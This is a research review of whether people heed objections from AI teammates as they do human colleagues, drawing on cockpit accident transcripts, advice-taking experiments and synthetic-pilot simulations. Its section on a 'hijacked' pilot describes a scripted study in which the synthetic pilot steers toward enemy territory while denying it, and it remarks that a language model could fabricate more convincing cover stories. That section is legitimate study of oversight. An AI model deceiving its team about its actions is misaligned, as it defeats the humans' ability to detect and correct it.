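# Whether people heed challenges from AI teammates as they heed human colleagues

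## What does heeding a challenge mean, and how often are human colleagues heeded?

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and one artificial agent that hold interdependent roles and work toward a common goal. Research on such teams comes mainly from human factors, computer science and robotics, and much of it concerns military work. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) distinguish these agents from ordinary automation by how people relate to them. A pilot treats an autopilot as part of the plane's controls and can easily check what it is doing. If an autonomous drone replaced the pilot's human wingman, the pilot would have to depend on a partner whose choices are much harder to predict.

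A challenge is an objection, correction or warning about a decision that a teammate has made or is about to make. The teammate heeds it by changing or re-examining the decision because of the challenge. Anyone who adds an AI agent to a team to catch errors has reason to care whether people heed its challenges as they heed a human colleague's. Few researchers have tested this directly. Most have studied related topics, such as advice, information sharing and trust, and their results are easy to misread unless the reader pays attention to terms and measures.

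### A warning in the cockpit

In 1993 the crew of an American aircraft, Kalitta 808, were coming in to land in Cuba and looking for a strobe light on the ground. The flight engineer said they were not getting their airspeed back, then told the others to keep it up. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) report in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* that the crew ignored both warnings. Later in the flight, according to Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, the engineer and the first officer called out a stall warning, and the captain answered, "I got it, back off." The aircraft stalled and crashed.

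The flight engineer could be replaced by a synthetic teammate, a software agent filling a role that a person would otherwise hold. If it tracked the airspeed and said the same words at the same moments, the captain might ignore it just as he ignored the engineer. He might also tune it out as one more alarm, or act at once because he thinks a machine is unlikely to misread an airspeed. We can't tell from the story which he would do.

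The engineer's warning differed from requested advice. Someone who asks for a second opinion expects one and usually hasn't decided yet, but the captain was already carrying out a plan, with a crew listening. The warning also did more than share information, because it implied that the plan was at fault. A remark like "There is a mountain to the north" doesn't criticize anyone's plan, although people do use such remarks as hints. On Air New Zealand 901, which flew into a mountain in Antarctica, the first officer asked where Mount Erebus was in relation to the aircraft, and Pandolfo and colleagues count the question as a muted warning.

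An order also differs from a challenge, because it takes the decision away from the person who was making it. The distinction is less clear in air traffic control. Pandolfo and colleagues count a controller's instruction as a voiced concern if it shows that something is wrong with the current course, as a call to climb away from high ground does, but they exclude routine clearances. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message*, a study of clinicians, defines speaking up as voicing a concern that challenges the status quo until the parties reach some resolution. By that definition, the first objection only starts a negotiation, so an observer who looks only at the next reply may miss a colleague giving way later.

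### What the measures capture

Most of the numbers in this field come from advice experiments. In the usual design a participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 100, is advised 140 and settles on 112, they have moved 12 of a possible 40, so the advice has a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Values outside that range occur when people move away from the advice or overshoot it, but *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an estimate that they make up perhaps fewer than 5% of cases. Researchers usually reset negative values to zero, which is a problem for studying objections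 because the measure then cannot show when a person moves away from the advice.

Many decisions, such as whether a flight crew lands or goes around, have no midpoint. For these, researchers count how often people switch after learning that someone disagrees. The count doesn't distinguish between people who only go along outwardly (compliance) and those who change their private belief (conversion).

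Workplace studies often report a looser measure, the share of recommendations that users accept. This can greatly overstate how often people heed a challenge, because it includes every case in which the user had already reached the same answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgments in all, in which an AI advised people on matters such as skin lesions, deepfakes and news headlines. The AI and the person disagreed in about a third of cases, and people switched to the AI's answer in fewer than a third of those. These rates imply that people's final answers matched the AI's about three quarters of the time, assuming that nobody who already agreed with it changed their answer. The looser measure would count all of those matches as acceptance.

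Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of behaviour. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which a path planner proposed new routes for an unmanned aircraft. When participants could see why the planner wanted a new route, they complied twice as often and their trust no longer correlated with compliance, so a questionnaire would have been a poor guide to what they did. Self-reports about human colleagues need the same caution. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) cites research that found no association between how well speakers felt heard, how well listeners thought they had listened, and how observers rated the listening.

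### Discounted compared with what?

Writers often say that people "discount" what a machine tells them. This can reasonably mean either that people give a machine's objection less weight than they would give a human colleague's, or that they give it less weight than the machine's accuracy warrants.

Suppose a team faces 100 objections to its plans, and 80 of them are right, so the plan is wrong in those 80 cases and right in the other 20. The team heeds 48 of the 80 right objections and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. It therefore makes the right decision 60 times, 48 by giving way and 12 by standing firm. If it had heeded every objection, it would have been right 80 times.

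| What the team does | Right objections heeded, of 80 | Wrong objections heeded, of 20 | Right decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every objection | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Gives way 56 times, at random | about 45 | about 11 | about 54 |
| The team in the example | 48 | 8 | 60 |
| Follows every objection | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Follows only the right ones | 80 | 0 | 100 |

The team gave way 56 times in all. If it had chosen those 56 at random, as in the second row, it would have made about 54 correct decisions overall. Telling good objections from bad ones therefore gained it roughly six correct decisions, but it lost far more by being reluctant to give way.

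Suppose a person with the same record objected to the same plans, and the team heeded 64 of the 80 right objections and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The team would then be discounting the AI by both benchmarks. If the team instead heeded only 40 of the person's right objections and 8 of the wrong ones, it would be heeding the AI more than the colleague but still making too little use of it. Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are the usual names for leaning away from or toward a machine relative to a human source. Finding either one doesn't show whether people heeded the machine as often as they should have.

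Berger and colleagues provide figures for the accuracy benchmark. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. These rates should be compared with the AI's accuracy when it disagreed with someone, which was roughly 62%, since right disagreements made up about 21% of all cases and wrong ones about 13%. Its overall accuracy was higher, at 77%, because that figure includes the easy cases on which everybody agrees. On these figures, people ended up right in a little over half of the disagreements, compared with 62% if they had always adopted the AI's answer and 38% if they had never done so.

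A comparison with people who judged the same cases without AI advice suggests one reason people kept their wrong answers. When one person was wrong and the AI was right, a second person working alone gave the same answer as the AI 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which advised people switched to it. So people could often find the right answer unaided, and having already answered seems to have been part of what kept advised people from accepting it. Berger and colleagues attribute the shortfall to too little reliance on the AI overall and too little ability to tell its good advice from its bad. The data are on AI advice to individuals, with no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether people would have heeded a colleague more often.

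The accuracy benchmark also treats every mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true of warnings. Abandoning a safe landing wastes some time and fuel, while continuing an unsafe one may destroy the aircraft. If wrongly rejecting a challenge does much more harm than wrongly accepting one, a sensible team gives way even to an objector who is usually mistaken. Constant objections from an agent weaken the case for giving way, because every false alarm takes up attention.

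### Label, behaviour and competence

If an experiment finds that crews ignore an AI's objections more often than a colleague's, the reason could be what the crews believed about who was speaking, how the agent spoke, or how often it was right.

To isolate the effect of the source label, which is what people are told about who is speaking, a researcher can give all participants the same message but tell half that a person wrote it and half that a machine did. The Chinese experiment *谁更听信AI?* ("Who believes AI more?") compared human and AI sources of advice and used the weight of advice as its outcome, with 196 participants in its first part. This kind of design can show that the label matters, but the reason may still be an assumption about quality, since people who expect software to be poor at a task will give its advice less weight for that reason alone.

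A teammate's behaviour covers timing, tone, reasons and persistence. Compliance with the path planner doubled when it showed its reasons, even though its label stayed the same. People may ignore an agent that interrupts a radio call with a warning for the same reasons they would ignore a rude first officer.

Competence is the agent's actual record. If half of a real system's objections are wrong, compared with one in ten of its human counterpart's, a crew is right to listen more to the human. Field studies of deployed systems usually vary label, behaviour and competence all at once. Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the machine, mix them differently, because participants believe they are dealing with a machine while the judgment and wording may be a human's. Whether the results of such a study apply to today's agents depends on how closely the hidden person kept to what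 an agent would do.

The distinction matters in practice because better training data will not remove a prejudice against the "AI" label, and a friendlier voice should not persuade people to heed an agent that is often wrong.

### How much weight people give one another's advice

People tend to rely more on their own estimate than on another person's, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* cites an early review that put the average weight of advice between 0.2 and 0.3, and a more recent meta-analysis of 129 samples and more than 17,000 participants that put it at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42).

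The usual benchmark for how much weight people should give advice is 0.5. Suppose two people make independent, unbiased estimates with the same error variance, σ². If one of them gives the other's estimate a weight w and their own a weight 1 − w, the final estimate has error variance (1 − w)²σ² + w²σ². This is smallest at w = 0.5, where it equals half of σ². The best weight is higher when the adviser is the better judge, rising to two thirds if the adviser has half the error variance.

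The same formula gives a variance of about 0.52σ² at the observed average of w = 0.39, barely worse than the optimum. Discounting would therefore do almost no harm if everybody moved 39% of the way. But the average could also be 0.39 if people adopted the advice outright 39% of the time and ignored it otherwise. Each final answer would then be one person's estimate, so the variance would stay at σ² and the benefit of a second opinion would disappear. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, is a meta-analysis built around such differences in strategy. The second pattern is more relevant to challenges, because a team that must either land or go around cannot compromise between the two.

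In the pooled studies, people gave advice an average weight of about 0.48 when the adviser's description suggested high quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor quality. The last two did not differ reliably. Some studies that found low weights appear to have gone unpublished, so the true average may be below 0.39. In 111 of the 129 samples, judge and adviser dealt with each other through a computer. The human benchmark therefore mostly reflects how people respond to a stranger's number on a screen, which is very different from hearing a challenge from a colleague close by, such as a flight engineer sitting two feet behind the captain.

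Researchers disagree about whether discounting other people's advice is a mistake. One defence is that people who think themselves well informed can reasonably take disagreement as evidence against the other person. The review *Social information use and social information waste* objects that this does not explain why anyone should feel better informed than a random stranger on a topic that neither knows well. It counts between 45 and 49 studies in which participants clearly gave others' information too little weight. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but points out that trusting too readily in everyday life can end very badly. A habit of caution formed in everyday life would look irrational in an experiment with an honest adviser. That seems a fair defence of the habit, although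 a cockpit or an operating theatre, where colleagues share a goal and have passed the same examinations, ought to be more like the experiment than like everyday life.

### How crews and clinical teams receive a colleague's challenge

What crews say in cockpit recordings is much closer to a true challenge. Noort and colleagues coded transcripts from 172 aviation accidents between 1962 and 2018. Somebody in the flight crew voiced a concern in all but two of them, although a common explanation of such accidents is that junior crew members are too intimidated to speak.

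The researchers scored the three turns of conversation after each concern, giving two points for immediate action, one for verbal agreement, none for silence and minus one for disagreement. The 1,090 responses averaged 0.89, a little short of verbal agreement. In 82 of the accidents, the crew listened effectively every time. In 33 others, crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns, in one case 33 times. Where listening was poor, people also raised fewer concerns later in the same transcript. Crews listened better to captains than to their juniors, but the test statistic printed for that comparison is too small to match the reported p-value, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

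Many of these crews heeded the warning and crashed anyway. On one military flight, the co-pilot mentioned birds and the captain agreed, but too late to avoid them, and 24 people died. On another flight, the crew recognised that the engines were failing but could do nothing, because the engines had already taken in ice. The sample contains only accidents, and flights on which a captain listened and nothing happened leave no published transcript. The figures can therefore show that crews sometimes ignore a sound warning when their own lives are at stake, but not how often pilots heed one another on an ordinary day.

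The scoring also ranks disagreement below silence, which is a problem because some challenges are wrong. In 2001 a Japanese controller told one aircraft to descend when he meant another, and the two nearly collided. When a bird strike stopped both engines of US Airways 1549, the controller offered a runway. The captain declined it and landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. Pandolfo and colleagues therefore built a coding scheme that records whether listeners engaged with a concern. Listeners engage when they implement it, decline it for a reason, question it or elaborate on it, but not when they dismiss it or give it only token listening. In a 1962 case of token listening, a South African crew confirmed that they were descending, did not descend, and hit another aircraft. In the broad sense, heeding a challenge means examining the decision again, so a captain who weighs an objection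 and keeps to the plan has heeded it.

The findings are somewhat less stark when near misses are included. Pandolfo and colleagues examined 172 voiced concerns in 45 incidents, a third of which ended with no deaths and no damage to the aircraft. They found that listeners rarely dismissed a concern openly, as in "back off". More often, listeners glossed over the point or answered a slightly different one. For example, the crew of Air Canada 759 had mistakenly lined up with a taxiway full of waiting aircraft when they told the controller that they saw lights on the runway. He correctly replied that the runway was empty, and they continued. He told them to abort the landing only after a pilot on the taxiway asked over the radio where they were going. In a larger set of 412 incidents, Pandolfo (2025), in *Safety listening*, found that listening restored a crew's grasp of the situation after it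 had broken down, and that this made the outcome less severe.

Hospital research has focused more on speakers than on listeners. Of the 26 studies in the review *Investigating voice in action teams*, 22 of them in healthcare, 23 treated speaking up as the outcome to explain. In *Associations of form and function of speaking up in anaesthesia*, however, Lemke, Burtscher and colleagues (2021) observed anaesthesia staff at work and recorded both the verbal reaction to a concern, such as approval, elaboration, rejection or no reply, and whether anyone then did what the speaker wanted. In *The influence of professional identity on how the receiver receives and responds*, 208 clinicians read two hypothetical scenarios in which a colleague challenged them. The speaker's discipline and seniority affected how they judged the exchange and how they expected to respond, though they may respond differently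 in a real emergency. *Silence, power and communication in the operating room* reports that staff sometimes leave a colleague's question or request unanswered, and that silence can be used to exert power.

People do not treat all human colleagues alike, so there is no single standard for an AI to match. In the laboratory study *Overriding in Teams*, pairs answered multiple-choice questions together, and there was some evidence that participants who disagreed with a partner were more willing to say so if the partner was a woman. The result of an experiment that compares an AI with a human teammate might depend on that teammate's sex, rank or profession.

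How people word their challenges also complicates the comparison. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, staff who took part in an obstetric simulation called explicit challenges to a team leader "insubordination" and "extraordinarily rare". With the patient awake and a partner in the room, they preferred to hint. People who seem to ignore a colleague's objection may therefore sometimes have failed to notice it. A study that compares a machine's outright warning with a midwife's hint changes both the wording and the source, so it can't show which one the surgeon responded to.

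## What did the experiments with synthetic pilots find?

While helping to develop a software pilot for a simulated drone, a research group in Arizona ran an experiment in which a person played the pilot and only the rest of the team's beliefs about that person varied. This design keeps wording from confusing the comparison. The group later put the software itself in the pilot's seat. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes both experiments, and several follow-up studies used the same simulator. The researchers measured coordination, information sharing, performance and trust, but not whether people changed their minds after the pilot objected to something, so the evidence on heeding is indirect.

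### The aircraft task

A team of three operates one remotely piloted aircraft and tries to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and knows the restrictions at each waypoint. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. Each sees different information, and they can communicate only by typed messages. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually contains 11 or 12 targets.

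Every target requires the same sequence of information, negotiation and feedback, and one late message can hold up the whole team. The navigator first sends the pilot the waypoint's name and type, any limits on airspeed and altitude, and the radius in which the aircraft must fly. The pilot and photographer then negotiate an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera and fall within the limits. Finally, the photographer tells the others whether the photo is good, so that the pilot can move on.

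A team starts each mission with 1,000 points and loses points for time spent in alarm states, missed targets and a slow rate of good photos. A separate score, target processing efficiency, starts at 1,000 for each target. It drops by one point for every second the aircraft spends inside the target's radius, and by another 200 if the team misses the photo.

A pilot would most naturally contradict a teammate during the negotiation step. In the sample messages that the experimenters wrote for participants in one experiment, the navigator limits airspeed to between 50 and 200, and the photographer asks the pilot to fly faster than 300. If both messages concerned the same target, a competent pilot would have to object to one of them, which would be a challenge in the full sense.

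Challenges between teammates are hard to find in the published data. In the first of the two experiments, an experimenter recorded certain behaviours as they occurred and counted arguments as "negative communication", along with badly timed and late messages. A navigator's worry that the aircraft looked off course counted as an inquiry about a teammate's status, and advice to the pilot to speed up counted as a suggestion. None of these categories shows whether anyone acted on the message.

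Typed messages also make silence ambiguous, because a teammate who doesn't respond to a warning may not have read it yet. When Cooke and her colleagues compared voice with text chat in 20 all-human teams, recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a chat message.

### A human pilot with a machine's label

The first of the two experiments tested whether it mattered if people were told their pilot was human or synthetic. Twenty teams of three completed five missions each, and in every team the pilot was an ordinary participant sitting in a separate room. The experimenters told the navigators and photographers of ten teams that their pilot was a person working elsewhere, and told those of the other ten that the pilot was a synthetic agent.

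Cooke and colleagues describe no limits on what the "synthetic" pilots could type, so these pilots could apparently joke, make typing errors and argue like anyone else. The two groups of pilots should therefore have been equally capable, and any difference between the teams would come from the label or from chance. But a pilot who chats like a person is not very convincing as a machine. When asked afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers in the "synthetic" teams said they had at some point suspected that the pilot was human. The researchers point out that the question was leading and may have prompted some of those answers. Nobody knows how many participants believed the label while they were flying, and disbelief would tend to shrink any effect the label had. So where the experiment found no difference, that is only weak evidence that labels don't matter.

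Average mission scores were almost identical, at 259 with a "remote" pilot and 256 with a "synthetic" one, and the number of messages hardly differed. Yet people told their pilot was synthetic agreed more strongly that it was a good team member (p = .003) and that they would want the same pilot again (p = .002). They also reported less workload by the last mission. However, there was no sign in the experiment that these pilots had more influence because people liked them.

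The teams with a "synthetic" pilot made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other teams. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a need to control the automation. However, the difference averaged over the five missions was not statistically significant (p = .45), and only its variation from mission to mission came close to significance. Teams also made more suggestions when they were doing badly on individual targets, so some of the extra suggestions may have been attempts to help a struggling pilot.

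By the same figures, the pilots themselves made few suggestions. Navigators and photographers made 91% of the suggestions in the "remote" teams and 95% in the "synthetic" teams, leaving roughly 46 from the "remote" pilots and 35 from the "synthetic" pilots over 50 missions in each condition. With pilots averaging less than one suggestion per mission, there would have been little to analyse even if someone had recorded which ones their teammates took up.

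*The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2018), a later analysis of this comparison, found that teams performed better and planned more when they believed the pilot was a remote human than when they believed it was synthetic. The performance difference was in how efficiently teams processed targets, which explains how the mission scores could be so close. The planning result is harder to reconcile with the 2016 report, which does not list planning among the behaviours that differed significantly between the groups.

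Demir and colleagues conclude that just believing the pilot was synthetic made it harder for teams to plan and to anticipate one another's needs. Perhaps people who think they are dealing with a program give it the next instruction without discussing what comes after. If so, the belief changed what people told the pilot, but not necessarily how they responded to what the pilot told them.

*Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, an early conference paper (Cooke and Myers, 2013), contains the most direct remark about heeding. It reported as a preliminary observation that teammates ignored the "synthetic" pilot and wrote to it tersely, compared with the "remote" one. If this held up, it would be evidence that people discount a teammate because of the label alone. But the 2016 report doesn't repeat the observation, and its figures can't confirm or refute it. The researchers counted messages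 regardless of length, so the totals would not reveal terseness, and they didn't publish how many messages went unanswered. The remark is a good reason to run a proper test, but it is weak evidence on its own.

Other researchers have used the same deception on a larger scale. In *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, 46 all-human teams completed a simulated task, and the experimenters led some of them to believe that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. The themes of interviews held afterwards differed between the types of team. But the interviews were about the experience of teamwork, so they provide little evidence on whether people heed challenges from AI teammates.

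### The ACT-R pilot

The second experiment used a real software pilot, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory built in ACT-R, a framework for modelling how people retrieve memories, acquire skills and carry out tasks step by step. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Separate components interpreted incoming messages, composed replies, flew the aircraft and kept track of the situation. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it scored 889 on the pilot's individual measure, better than the human novices later did.

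Working with people was harder because the model could not handle the many ways they phrase things. The researchers therefore gave participants templates and advised them to write as if their teammates might not be native English speakers. "Raise altitude above 3000 for H-area" was a good message, while "A>3000" was too cryptic. The photographer's templates were mostly instructions to the pilot, such as to climb, slow down or go back to a target, which made the exchange rather one-sided from the start.

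Thirty teams took part, ten with each of three kinds of pilot. The pilot was the ACT-R model in the first group, an inexperienced participant in the second, and a trained experimenter in the third. The experimenter followed a script, asking for information and passing it on at the right time.

| Average result | ACT-R pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
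| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Experimenters' rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Teams with the ACT-R pilot did about as well overall as teams with a novice pilot, with no statistically significant difference in mission scores (p = .178). But they processed targets less efficiently, and the ACT-R pilot flew worse than the novices. Its score fell over the first four missions, while the novices' scores rose. In four missions it stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote clearly and on time, and the researchers estimated the missing mission scores statistically.

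The researchers also looked at whether people pushed information (sent it before anyone asked) or pulled it (asked for it). They concluded that teams with the ACT-R model pulled more than they pushed, but their counts only partly support this. The ACT-R teams did give the fewest status updates and repeat the most requests, but they also asked far fewer questions about one another's status than the novice teams did (5.5 compared with 14.2 in the first mission). By the fifth mission the novice teams had cut their questions to 7.4, presumably because they had learned what their teammates needed, while the ACT-R teams' figure had barely changed. It seems more accurate to say that the ACT-R teams were quiet and never got into the habit of anticipating one another's needs.

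The expert pilot's influence extended well beyond flying skill. Teams with an expert pilot scored about 60% higher than teams with a novice, and their odds of dealing successfully with a surprise, such as a new target, were about four times as high. The researchers later called this influence entrainment, meaning that one member's timing spreads to the rest of the team. The results show that a pilot can change what teammates do by asking for the right thing at the right moment. But a question such as "What altitude do you need?" is easier to accept than a challenge such as "That altitude is wrong."

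The ACT-R experiment can't isolate the effect of working with a machine, because the software and the human pilots differed in label, behaviour and competence. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, suggest that the model harmed its teams because it communicated and coordinated poorly, rather than because it was artificial. That seems the better explanation, because when only the label changed, mission scores stayed level and nothing like the model's silences or repeated requests appeared. The label may still have had some effect on planning and efficiency.

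### Failures and a hijacked pilot

In the third main experiment, reported in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues deliberately introduced problems. They recruited 22 pairs of people to act as navigator and photographer. In this Wizard of Oz study, an experimenter played the pilot, using a restricted vocabulary similar to the ACT-R model's. The teams flew ten missions over two sessions, a week or two apart.

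The researchers introduced three kinds of problems. In an automation failure, part of the information display stopped working and the team had to get the missing data from someone else. In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team needed, for example by leaving a target before the photographer had finished. In the cyber-attack, the aircraft flew toward enemy territory while the pilot denied that it was going there. Teams overcame 65% of the automation failures and 64% of the autonomy failures, but only nine of the 22 teams (41%) dealt with the attack.

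Here the humans had to notice that the pilot was wrong and correct it, which reverses the usual direction of a challenge. But the hijacked pilot's denials are the closest these experiments come to a synthetic teammate openly contradicting a person. A navigator who wrote that the aircraft was going the wrong way could expect the pilot to deny it. Accepting that denial would mean heeding a false objection from a machine.

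The 13 unsuccessful teams arguably trusted the pilot too much. During training, the experimenters had pointed out the forbidden waypoint to the navigator and explained that, if the aircraft headed for it, the remedy was a single message to "intelligence", a role played by the experimenter. A team that saw the aircraft go off course and did nothing because the pilot said all was well would clearly have relied on the pilot too heavily.

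The failure rate doesn't show that this is what happened. A team failed if nobody looked at the route, if somebody looked but believed the denial, or if the team argued with the pilot but never contacted intelligence. Believing the denial is misplaced trust in the pilot, and not looking may be a milder form of it, but a team that argued with the pilot hardly trusted it. The attack also happened only once, in the last ten minutes of the tenth and busiest mission. Teams had no chance to practise dealing with it, although they had had many chances with the other failures.

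The questionnaires don't suggest blind trust in the pilot either. Average trust in it fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second, on a five-point scale. Participants wanted a way to monitor the pilot more than they wanted a way to monitor their human teammate (4.18 compared with 3.30). They were also less comfortable giving the pilot a critical task that they couldn't monitor (2.67 compared with 3.63). McNeese and colleagues describe 5 as strong disagreement in one passage and strong agreement in another, but only the second version fits their conclusions. A more serious problem is that participants filled in the second questionnaire after the attack, which may have caused some of the loss of trust.

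People can also distrust a pilot in general and still miss a particular error. A photographer may have a low opinion of the pilot but be too busy with camera settings to look at the map. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate in a Dynamic*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by the group in which teams recovered best from autonomy failures when their trust was moderate, and less well when it was very low or very high. Some teams may therefore have trusted the pilot too much while others had given up on it, and an average hides that difference. The experiment also can't show whether people would have caught a compromised human colleague more often, because no team believed its pilot was human.

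McNeese and colleagues also report that low-performing teams trusted the synthetic pilot less than other teams, but the evidence is thin. They sorted the teams into three performance groups and compared answers to 25 questions. The groups' answers differed on six, but five of these were about the human teammate. The sixth was about whether participants would tell the pilot about their own mistakes, and the middle group was the most willing. Even if low trust and poor performance go together, the researchers acknowledge that either could cause the other.

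### What training changed

Johnson and colleagues tested whether training helps teams handle a faulty synthetic pilot. They assigned each of 30 teams to one of three kinds of training before the teams flew five missions. An experimenter again played the pilot, and failures began in the second mission.

Ten teams received calibration training, which aimed to give them realistic expectations of the pilot. They saw slides describing it as still in development and prone to mistakes, and in a practice mission it responded so slowly that they had to resend a message. After the last mission, these teams agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than teams with ordinary training did (p = .002). Scores on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence did not differ reliably. The training didn't help the teams overcome more failures, perhaps because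 only the pilot could steer, so they had to work through it or give up, however much they trusted it.

Another ten teams received coordination training. During their practice mission, the pilot asked for missing information after 20 seconds, compared with 60 seconds in the other two groups. These teams later overcame more autonomy failures than the teams with ordinary training (p = .024) and processed targets more efficiently (p = .007). They also sent more information for each request they made. They were no better at handling automation failures, which usually required routing information in an unfamiliar way.

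This is probably the best evidence from the simulator that people respond to a teammate they believe is a machine. The pilot prompted them for about 40 minutes, and they kept sharing information more promptly after it returned to its slower script. The prompts may not be the only cause, because the training slides for these teams also encouraged them to pass on essential information. Still, the result counts against any simple claim that people ignore a synthetic teammate. Behaviour also diverged from trust, much as it did in the path-planner experiment. The teams with coordination training handled autonomy failures better than the ordinary teams, yet by the end they trusted the pilot less than the teams with calibration training did (p = .049).

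Bhatti and colleagues studied unrequested information in 30 teams with the same three kinds of training. When failures began, people volunteered more information to nearly everyone, and the most went from the navigator to the pilot. The pilot volunteered nothing because its script didn't allow it to. Trust in the pilot fell at the same time, which is unsurprising because several of the failures originated with it.

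The researchers conclude that volunteering information was associated with growing trust between the human teammates, but not with trust in the synthetic pilot. They base this on average results across conditions, not on whether the people who volunteered more information also trusted more. According to the summary, trust between the humans rose, but in the detailed results navigators trusted photographers more before the failures than during them. The evidence that trust in the pilot declined is stronger.

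### Could these pilots have challenged anyone?

These experiments are mainly about coordination, and they don't show whether people discount a synthetic teammate's objections or take them seriously. The scripted pilot in the training study never volunteered information, so it couldn't give a warning. The ACT-R model mostly asked for what it needed and carried out instructions. The human pilots in the label experiment were free to object, but any objections they made can't be separated from the arguments and suggestions.

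Another problem is that the pilot controls the aircraft. A flight engineer who sees the airspeed falling has to persuade the captain. A synthetic pilot can fly at 200 instead of telling the photographer that 300 is too fast, and the photographer can't overrule it. Even if the pilot had objected and got its way, that might show only that it controlled the aircraft.

A fairer test would have the pilot object to something it doesn't control, such as the navigator's choice of route. The experimenters could make some of the objections right and others wrong, word them identically, and tell half the teams that the pilot was human. They could then count how often navigators changed or rechecked the route. The simulator already logs every message, so this would mainly need a new script. Because the three roles are peers, testing whether rank matters would need a separate design.

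Much of what the ACT-R teams experienced was due to the software of the time. Language models can read abbreviations and misspellings, answer in ordinary sentences and explain why they disagree, so there is little reason to expect the same repeated requests or need for templates. The poor efficiency of the ACT-R teams is therefore a poor basis for predicting how people will work with a language model. The Wizard of Oz studies have a similar limit because the person typing was imitating an agent with a small vocabulary.

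The label findings may also be out of date. When Cooke and her colleagues told participants in the early 2010s that their pilot was synthetic, few of them could have had much experience talking with a capable machine. Someone who uses a language model every day will expect different things from a pilot described that way, and might plan with it more readily or check it less, but we can't tell which from the old results.

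The findings about how the work was divided depend least on the software. Any agent that asks for information early may teach its teammates to send it early, and any agent that alone controls the aircraft will be hard to work around when it fails. The hijacked pilot is also still relevant, but it is hard to say whether a language model would make that situation better or worse. It could invent a much more convincing account of why the aircraft was on course than a pilot with a restricted vocabulary could, but a suspicious navigator could also question it more closely and compare its answers with the map.

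## Do people give machine advice less weight than human advice?

Most research on this question studies individuals rather than teams. Usually on a web page, a person makes an estimate or a choice, sees advice and decides what to do with it. Researchers can therefore keep the advice identical and change only its supposed source, which the Arizona experimenters could not do while a live pilot typed freely. However, nearly all the evidence is about taking advice or choosing between forecasters. Only one set of experiments, from late 2026, had an adviser argue against an answer someone had already given.

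Two well-known papers, published four years apart, appear to give opposite answers.

### After people see an algorithm err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on forecasts. In the first of five studies, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer. They predicted the class percentile real students had achieved, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

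One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and learned how accurate they were, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

People who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters. The humans' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the forecasts about students, and 90–97% larger when ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group also bet on it less often than people who had never seen it perform. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04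 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

Inflated expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, with 1,036 participants, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. It got six right, and people who had seen it perform still expected about 15.

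The results do not fully support the common reading that people forgive mistakes in a person that they would not forgive in a machine, because in four of the five studies the human forecaster was the participant. Only the last study, with 354 participants, offered a choice between the model and another person, which is the comparison relevant to colleagues. Seeing the model's forecasts again made people less likely to bet on it. Confidence fell by similar amounts once participants had seen the forecasts, from 3.30 to 2.86 for the model and from 3.11 to 2.79 for the other person. However, seeing the person's mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to bet on that person.

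### Identical advice, different labels

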